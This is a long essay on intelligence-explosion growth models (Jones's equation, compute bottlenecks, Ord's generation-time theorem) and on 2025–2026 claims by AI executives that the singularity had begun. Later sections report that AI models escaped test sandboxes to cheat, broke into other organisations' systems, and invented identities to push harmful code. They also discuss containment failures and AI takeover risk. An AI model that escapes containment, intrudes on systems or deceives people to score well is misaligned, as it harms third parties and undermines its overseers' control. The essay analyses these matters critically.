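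Ord shows that part of this argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so measured by those odds, the programs have improved exponentially. This doesn't answer Thorstad's broader demand that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence name the scale and explain why a machine that far up it would be so powerful.

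He finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides the evidence he asks for. Chalmers's main example, Turing's design of a computer, comes from only one moment in history, and that moment was at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

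Bostrom's equation for infinite growth assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. To support this, he imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and that intelligence did not double whenever the hardware did. This removes Bostrom's historical evidence that improvement gets easier, but it doesn't show that improvement gets harder fast enough to cancel the extra effort that machines could supply.

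### A growth equation for AI research

Most recent work puts that contest between effort and difficulty into a single equation, the one Sandberg discussed for knowledge:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability or efficiency of AI, dA/dt the rate at which it improves, and k a constant. The exponent r comes from a model that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

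L is the number of researchers and δ their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage falls. The figures for Moore's law correspond to a β of about 0.2, if λ is 1.

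With human researchers alone, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential unless their number keeps rising. AI changes this by becoming a researcher itself. Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI uses its chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L equals a fixed amount of computing power multiplied by A. Substituting this for L turns the exponent of A into

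r = 1 + λ − β

As with φ in Sandberg's version, A grows more slowly than an exponential if r is below 1, exponentially if r is 1, and to infinity by a definite date if r is above 1. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year, A reaches infinity after one year if r is 2, two years if r is 1.5, and ten years if r is 1.1. Because r exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β, the outcome depends on whether the extra researchers speed up progress more than the rising difficulty slows it.

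In this version of the model, the machines become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as a lower limit because the machines could also use their research to become more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, better technology gets more AI work out of each unit of computing and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because each task depends on the others, if people still had to do a tenth of them, running more copies of the same AI would soon stop helping, and further progress would require an AI that could take over those remaining tasks.

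### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Past growth rates offer one way to compare λ with β. In Jones's model, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ divided by A^β. For that rate to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, which means that

λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

This ratio, the return to research, is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Many published estimates are of this ratio, and some researchers also call it r.

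*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available measurements. Two estimates of how fast language models' efficiency improves in the main stage of training are 2.5 times a year, for the largest models, and 3 times a year. A third estimate, which covers the whole training process, is 10 times a year. Research effort combines staff and chips. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and total chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows the resulting ratios.

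| Efficiency improves each year by a factor of | Ratio if effort doubles each year | Ratio if effort grows 3.3-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

All but two of these ratios favour an explosion, but nobody outside the companies knows which row and column are most accurate.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined past progress in AI software and concluded that feedback from automated research could well overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. Allowing also for the initial speed-up from automation and for limits on how efficient software can become, they estimated a roughly 60% chance that an explosion would compress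 more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these figures are informed guesses.

The data behind all such estimates are poor. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward) put a lot of probability above the threshold of 1, but their ranges also extend below it. The measures of research inputs and outputs are also very imperfect. For example, a company's total headcount, used as a measure of input, includes sales and office staff.

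Cunningham and colleagues add two links to the chain, from greater efficiency to more capable AI and from more capable AI to more productive research. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the return to research multiplied by the strength of both links exceeds 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. By this rough calculation, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, but they add that the 9% has been rising.

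Even if the product passed 1, the acceleration might not last. AI is likely to help more with research tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, than with designing new kinds of network. Suppose a training run needs two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other, the run still needs 50.5% of the original computing, so its overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. It is the same bottleneck Thorstad described, and progress would resume only if AI learned to improve the other process too.

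### The dispute over computing power

AI research requires computers to test ideas as well as people or machines to think of them. If the number of artificial researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments. Some AI researchers expect this to stall any intelligence explosion that relies on software alone. Others reply that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

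Economists express the disagreement as a single number, the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma), which measures how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. Suppose thinking and computing count equally at first, and the amount of thinking then rises 100-fold on the same chips. Effective research effort would rise about 35-fold if σ were 2.58, not quite twofold if σ were 0.5, and not at all if σ were 0.

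The threshold for σ is again 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, software alone can produce an intelligence explosion whenever λ exceeds β, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, however many artificial researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find with each advance. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

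Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs should use σ% more computing per researcher. They found a σ of 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

They then repeated the calculation, counting experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, and got a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while a full-size experiment became more expensive as the models grew. Companies spent a rising share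 of their budgets on computing, which looks like a switch to a cheaper substitute for researchers if one counts computing power, but like paying more for something indispensable if one counts full-size experiments.

The evidence is too thin to decide between them. It consists of 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of it. They assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in the same year OpenAI devoted 90% of its research and development computing to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same from year to year, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year,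 although the −0.10 is supposed to measure how companies respond to changes in the cost of those experiments.

The more favourable result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls their findings inconclusive.

Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If researchers could reliably learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. AI systems that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could keep reducing the need for computing power. A shortage of chips also need not be permanent, because a company with better AI earns more and can buy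 more chips. But that feedback loop depends on building factories and power stations, so it would be much slower than one that depends on software alone.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

Even if r is above 1 and computing power is plentiful, any real improvement needs time to take effect, and the equation leaves this out. It treats growth as continuous, so every tiny gain in ability immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can contribute anything. Ord proved in August 2026 that this difference matters a great deal.

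He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which listeners hardly notice. In AI research the steps can last months or years.

Suppose that r is 1.5, k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. In the continuous model, A equals 1/(1 − t/2)² after t years, which becomes infinite when t is 2. Now suppose instead that AI improves in rounds of half a year. In each round it gains half a year's growth at the rate set by its ability at the start of the round:

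new A = A + ½ · A^1.5

The first round takes A from 1 to 1.5, and the next adds half of 1.5^1.5, or about 0.92.

| Years | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | Infinite | – | – | – |
| Half-year rounds | 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 72 | 4,078 | 25 million |

After two years, A is only about 8.8, but three years later it has passed 24 million. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The absence of a mathematical singularity would still do little to reassure people living through such growth.

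Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Growth reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The gains in A add up without limit.

Rounds that each take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, meet the condition on time. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on do not, because their total grows without limit even though the rounds shrink towards zero. Larger gains can't make up for this. Ord imagines a machine whose rounds shrink in this slower way while each one multiplies its ability, A, by 2^A, an enormous factor once A is large, and it still never reaches infinity. Another machine, whose rounds shrink very slightly faster, does reach infinity, although it adds only 1, then a half, then a third and so on to its ability.

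A true mathematical singularity depends mainly on shortening the rounds of self-improvement, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten them towards zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes the system good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

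He thinks a sequence of phases is more plausible. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As machines take over, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. For example, if each round adds 10% and the rounds shorten from a year to a month, annual growth rises from 10% to about 214% and then stays there, though someone who saw only the rise might conclude that growth would soon become infinite.

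The theorem therefore makes rising growth rates weaker evidence for a singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the simple equation would put r above 1 and predict that AI would become infinitely capable by a definite date. But if the percentage kept rising by 10 points a month, AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year, and its capability would never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, since these are a better guide to where the growth is heading than the growth rates are.

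### Scales that reach infinity, and ceilings

Researchers also have to decide what A stands for, and some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average number of tasks a system completes before it fails. A system that succeeds 90% of the time fails once in ten tasks, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once in 1,000. At 100% the measure is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

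Ord warns that a popular measure of AI progress behaves in a similar way. The research group METR reports a "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of computer work in the test, but the system might still be uncreative or slow to learn. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early description of spacetime gave infinite values. Physicists took decades to establish that those infinities came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre.

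Researchers who measure A directly and those who use its logarithm would agree on whether a singularity is coming, because if A goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. They might disagree on whether growth is faster than exponential, because exponential growth in A is only linear growth in its logarithm.

The range of abilities being measured matters more. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI could become dramatically better at making its own software more efficient while improving slowly at work that a computer cannot easily grade. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not produce good performance in subjects where no automatic test can tell a good answer from a bad one.

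Real growth would also meet a ceiling, and Ord lists several possible ones. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The solar system has only one star to supply energy, out of roughly 200 billion in the galaxy. Well before either of those limits, progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or when the training data contain nothing more to learn. The process might even stall because of flaws in the AI that started it. Two intelligence explosions with different starting points could end at very different levels, although people often imagine that any such explosion would end in near-omniscience.

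### What a few years of data can show

Measurements of AI progress cover only a short stretch of any such growth curve. Thorstad objects that Chalmers drew a conclusion about all future progress from a single point, and Ord shows that sceptics face the same difficulty. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so returns measured over a few years can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Those returns are evidence, but it also matters how they are changing and how short the rounds of improvement can become.

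The different futures also look similar at the start. If the first doubling of A took six months, then in the continuous model A would grow 32-fold in about 26 months with an r of 1.1, 30 months with an r of 1, and 35 months with an r of 0.9. With an r of 1.1, A would reach infinity after about seven and a half years, while with an r of 0.9 each doubling would take longer than the last. Existing measurements of efficiency differ from one another by a factor of four in a single year, so they could not distinguish these cases.

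A sceptic about the singularity can still expect very fast change. Thorstad argues that if growth is slower than Bostrom supposed, people who fear an AI takeover need a stronger argument that one system could get far ahead, because its rivals and the public would have more time to react. How much more time they would have depends on the speed of growth, and Ord points out that AI doing research could be dangerous even if it only multiplied the pace of progress by a constant. If that constant were ten, each year would bring a decade of advances at the old rate, without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck, in which a tenth of the work can't be sped up, still allows a tenfold speed-up.

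## 2023 to 2026: claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun, although researchers had not settled whether AI self-improvement would speed up or stall. Elon Musk, who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, made the claim most often.

### From the pause letter to "Welcome to the Singularity"

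In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's 2015 letter had asked only for more research. About two weeks before the 2023 letter, Musk had registered an AI company in Nevada. When he presented it as xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic.

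Musk planned to keep xAI's systems safe by making them as curious as possible about the universe. He argued that a curious machine would find a world with people in it more interesting than one without. This is a weak safeguard, because a machine that valued people as objects of study, as biologists value mice, would have no reason to leave them in charge or to keep eight billion of them.

In February 2025 Musk wrote that people were on "the event horizon of the singularity", a reference to the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. That July, while presenting xAI's model Grok 4, he said "an immense intelligence explosion" was beginning, according to Windows Central. He also thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, as Fortune (2025) reports, and that an economy run by humans would one day look like cavemen throwing sticks into a fire.

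In January 2026 Musk went further, saying on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse quotes him as calling it a point of no return. At the end of the month he described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents message one another, as "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026) points out in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of the network's most sensational posts, or prompted the agents to write them. On 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a summary of recent advances in AI.

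Musk made his strongest statement on 22 November, when he posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026), an article on the Dutch blog GeenStijl, embeds the post and presents it as his response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers that a mathematician had just solved with AI. In another post that day, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (凤凰网, 2026), Musk explained that many theorems had assumed the hypothesis and no longer depend on that condition, and he called the proof one more stunning achievement of superintelligence.

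These statements mean different things. In July 2025 Musk used Good's term, so he was making the explosion claim. In January 2026 he said that AI was growing "exponentially" because of better algorithms, chips and data, which is the acceleration claim. He added that the change was irreversible, which none of the three claims requires. In November he was talking about a level of ability, but one proof, however great, shows superhuman skill at only one kind of mental task. Musk also seems to use "superintelligence" as a name for today's AI. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that on the day of his announcement Musk wrote that SpaceX had not used AI to land a spacecraft, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future".

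### Rivals as inspectors

Musk was still worried in July 2026, when he told The Economist that AI could move him from "exhilaration to terror" within a day, and that he had decided to look on the bright side. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that this choice suits his business interests. He also acknowledged in the interview that increasingly powerful AI systems brought imminent risks, and said he expected AI to control almost everything eventually.

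Musk proposed that the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, inspect one another's new models for a week or two before release and report any dangers to the US and Chinese governments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, adds that Musk wanted the government to act only if a company failed to fix a problem that a rival had reported. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. In 2017 he had asked state governors to regulate AI before any disaster happened, so by 2026 he trusted governments much less.

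Competitors have the knowledge to find faults and a reason to look for them, but they also have a reason to delay one another, or to go easy on a rival who will soon be inspecting them. The timing is a bigger weakness. In the best-known incident of that summer, OpenAI's models reached another company's systems during an internal test, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Musk gave the interview on the Monday of that week, before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

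### Musk's dated forecasts

Since 2014 Musk has often put dates on his predictions about AI. In November 2014 he posted a comment on the website Edge, soon deleted, that put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. He told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. When he presented xAI in 2023, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports the two April 2024 forecasts in the table and an older one for AGI. He made the January 2026 forecast in a discussion at Davos, which The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) quotes. He gave the last two forecasts to The Economist.

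| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Risk of something seriously dangerous from AI | 2019, or 2024 at most | No AI disaster by then, but too vague to score |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Wrong |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Before April 2024 | Full AGI | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
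| April 2024 | AI smarter than every human on Earth | April 2029 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| July 2026 | AI may surpass the sum of all human intelligence | July 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | Money meaningless because goods are so plentiful | July 2036 | Open |

At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would become smarter than any human within two years, which implies that his earlier forecast of the end of 2025 was wrong. The new prediction also seems inconsistent with his announcement a few weeks earlier that the singularity had already begun, since he had described it as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence.

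Musk's date for AI to outdo humanity as a whole has also moved back. In April 2024 he thought this was five years away, and in July 2026 he still did. The wording differs slightly, and the second forecast may have been for something harder, since a machine could be smarter than each person separately without surpassing everyone together. He had also become more cautious, saying in 2026 only that it "may" happen. Some of the coverage left out that caution, as in the title of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*.

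A forecaster who keeps predicting early dates will eventually be right if the event happens, so a correct prediction for 2027 would not show much skill. A new forecast from someone who rarely changes theirs is better evidence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had kept the same AGI forecast for nearly two decades. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he moved it forward on 25 November.

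### Altman's gentle singularity and Hassabis's foothills

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", but he expected the change to come gradually, with each new wonder soon becoming routine. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve and called the help that AI gave to AI researchers a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Altman was mainly making the acceleration claim, along with an early and modest form of the explosion claim. He did not make the unpredictability claim and instead offered predictions, including that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach new insights. The mathematical results of that year bear this prediction out.

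Thirteen months later Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He thought it would be "hugely positive" for the world.

In Altman's version of the singularity, people stay in control and daily life goes on as usual, so almost any new AI ability can count as a sign that it has begun. This makes the claim very hard to refute. It also fits badly with the word "singularity", because a smooth exponential curve has no special point, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth observed. Altman had written nearly the same thing in his essay, so by his own account the feeling of having reached "the moment" is not evidence of having reached a special point.

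Demis Hassabis, whose warning had first drawn Musk's attention to AI, was more careful, saying that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes the phrase in an article on his decision to hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and concentrate on the future of AGI. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, which makes Hassabis's remark a version of the explosion claim, though the phrase alone would fit any of the three claims. Unlike Altman and Musk, he was describing an approach to the singularity, since foothills come before the mountain.

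### The evidence they pointed to

Musk's post of 22 July replied to a list of recent advances, and the articles about Altman's remark mention mostly the same ones. These are either new results in mathematics and computing or security incidents.

OpenAI told officials in Washington that summer that its next model, Astra, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Such results show that AI can do original work at a very high level in some subjects, but not that it is improving itself, because a machine could prove theorems without making its successor any better. They are more relevant to the part of the unpredictability claim about results people cannot understand.

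In the first incident, OpenAI was testing two of its models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. The models got out and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI says they did this to cheat on the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also left a test environment and broken into several organisations' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute then described an unusually permissive test in which an Anthropic agent invented identities and tried to persuade a real developer to accept harmful code. Axios reports no known harm from that case.

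Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these events fell short of a singularity. The models in OpenAI's test had crossed a boundary, but they were carrying out a task that people had set them, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still switch them off. These are good reasons to reject the claim that the singularity had begun, but they do little to allay Hawking's fear, because his argument from competence did not depend on machines inventing their own goals. The incidents are small examples of machines pursuing a given goal by means their makers did not intend, so they support his warning more than they support the claim that the singularity had begun.

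### A word without an agreed meaning

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives has defined the word, and argues that none of its usual definitions has been met. People can still shut AI systems down, so technology has not escaped human control. People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects they will, and they can still see some way into the future. Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, and Marcus thinks it "laughable" to suppose that one exists.

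The complaint about definitions still applies. VentureBeat concluded in late November that humanity was not yet in a singularity, because human researchers still set the agenda, suggest the first strategies and have to interpret the machines' results. Yet it added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" without saying which threshold, so no evidence could disprove the claim.

Marcus's point about control is partly right, but it depends on what "can" means. He accepts that companies don't switch their systems off, and blames greed. If competition stops every company from slowing down, as Vinge predicted, then the power to stop is only theoretical. Marcus himself thinks superintelligence could escape human control unless people take safety much more seriously, although he does not expect it this decade.

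He also argues that employers who boasted of replacing workers with AI have quietly begun to hire again. This is relevant to Musk's promise of abundance, but it is little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, which could be well under way in a few laboratories before it affected employment elsewhere. Axios similarly argues that companies and governments may take a long time to adopt AI abilities the laboratories already have.

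### Poor safeguards or runaway machines

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face incident on "incompetence on both sides". He thought OpenAI had not built a proper sandbox. He told Live Science that he and his colleagues had designed a system for Britain's National Health Service that handles confidential data safely behind two firewalls, and that the country's financial regulator has for years run automated traders in a secure sandbox. Marcus agrees, noting that a person at OpenAI started the test and that a physical barrier or ordinary filters would have prevented the escape.

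They are probably right that better engineering would have stopped these particular models. But Crowcroft's examples are less reassuring than he intends. A trading program doesn't search for weaknesses in the system that contains it, whereas OpenAI was testing its models on that skill. A sandbox that contains one generation of models may not contain the next. And if the companies building the most capable systems lack "proper network expertise", as Crowcroft says, their incompetence is part of the danger. Warnings about AI have always concerned the people in charge as well as the machines, as in Musk's story of the man who is sure he can control the demon with holy water.

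Similar incidents at two companies within weeks also make it less likely that the problem was one firm's mistake. They are not evidence of a singularity, because weak containment and a capable program are enough to explain them without self-improving AI.

### Uneven abilities, and how fast the gaps closed

Seth's main objection was that AI is very good at some things and poor at others, whereas the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". That standard is fair for Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, but too strict for the claim of an intelligence explosion, which requires only a machine that is very good at AI research.

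As evidence of the gaps, Live Science cited ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the solver has to work out the rules by trying things. On 24 July the best AI system scored 30.2%, far below the nearly 100% that people generally score. But when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March, it had found that the leading models scored below 1%.

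By November the gap was much smaller. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The OpenAI model gained almost 30 points from the change of setup alone, so scores on this test depend partly on the software around the model.

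Arguments that used the July score to show that AI was far from human level were out of date within four months, so it is risky to base a case against the singularity on any single thing that AI cannot yet do. But a perfect score on this test is not evidence of superintelligence. Ordinary people also get nearly everything right, so it shows at most that a machine has caught up with them on puzzles of this kind.

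Marcus used a harder standard, a list of ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. In July 2026 he counted "no more than two" that AI could do.

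That count predates the autumn's mathematical results, which bear on at least two of the tasks. No Nobel Prize exists for mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is plainly a discovery of that rank, even though a mathematician guided the AI towards it. The proof was also released in a computer-checked form. So a fair count in December would probably be higher than in July. But the autumn's results have no bearing on screenplays, and they came mostly from mathematics, one of the two subjects in which Seth had already said AI was very good. AI's abilities were still uneven, as he had described. The strong ones had become much stronger, and some of the weak ones were catching up.

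Seth also thinks that people will be able to recognise a singularity only in hindsight. If he is right, this applies to denials as well as announcements, and neither Altman nor Marcus could have known in July 2026 whether one had begun.

### Who gains from the claim

Crowcroft's bluntest charge was that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Musk and Anthropic did have commercial motives. Musk was trying to raise billions for xAI in April 2024, when he forecast machines smarter than people by the end of 2025. His January 2026 podcast remark appeared as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a day before Levent Alpöge, one of its mathematicians, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Chinese report, Alpöge admitted the timing was bad.

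A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. A computer can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and helping a share price doesn't make the proof any less correct. Nobody can check the claim that "we are in the Singularity" in the same way, so the speaker's interests matter much more in that case.

Executives also issue warnings, which seem unlikely to help sell their products. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him as saying that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang thought the remaining obstacles were know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experiments.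 His post contains both the explosion claim and the unpredictability claim, because he expected progress in nearly every field to become too fast for humans to understand or monitor. Unlike Musk, he put all this in the future and denied that it was inevitable.

Even such warnings may be self-interested. Analysts cited in The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said the companies hoped to deflect criticism, shape the coming regulation and draw some attention away from Anthropic. That may be true, but if self-interest can explain boasts and warnings equally well, it can't help anyone decide which to believe.

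### The warning in November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model so that its answers get better ratings. He gave the fullest recent version of the warning in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

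Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He began with what he called his most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American army (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover.

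*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate for the coming year alone. If the risk stayed at 10% a year for three years, the total would be about 27%. The estimate also explains a remark by Christiano that otherwise sounds exaggerated. He told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). If a takeover has a 10% chance of happening next year and would kill one person in ten, each person has a 1% risk of dying from it. A healthy 40-year-old's risk of dying from everything else in a year is well below that. This reasoning depends on the 10% estimate, which is a personal judgment.

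His reason for it is more specific than anything Hawking or Musk offered in 2014. Training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and models are learning to exploit the difference. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes this part of the argument. In his lectures, Christiano discussed one example, the OpenAI models that broke out of a test to cheat on it. He said that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen".

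If a takeover were near, incidents like those of the summer would very likely come first. But they would also be likely if companies were testing capable models carelessly and then learned to contain them, as Crowcroft would expect. The incidents are therefore some evidence for his forecast of a takeover, but they cannot justify a figure of 10% by themselves. They do show that models sometimes pursue a high score by means their developers never intended, even when that involves breaking into another company's systems.

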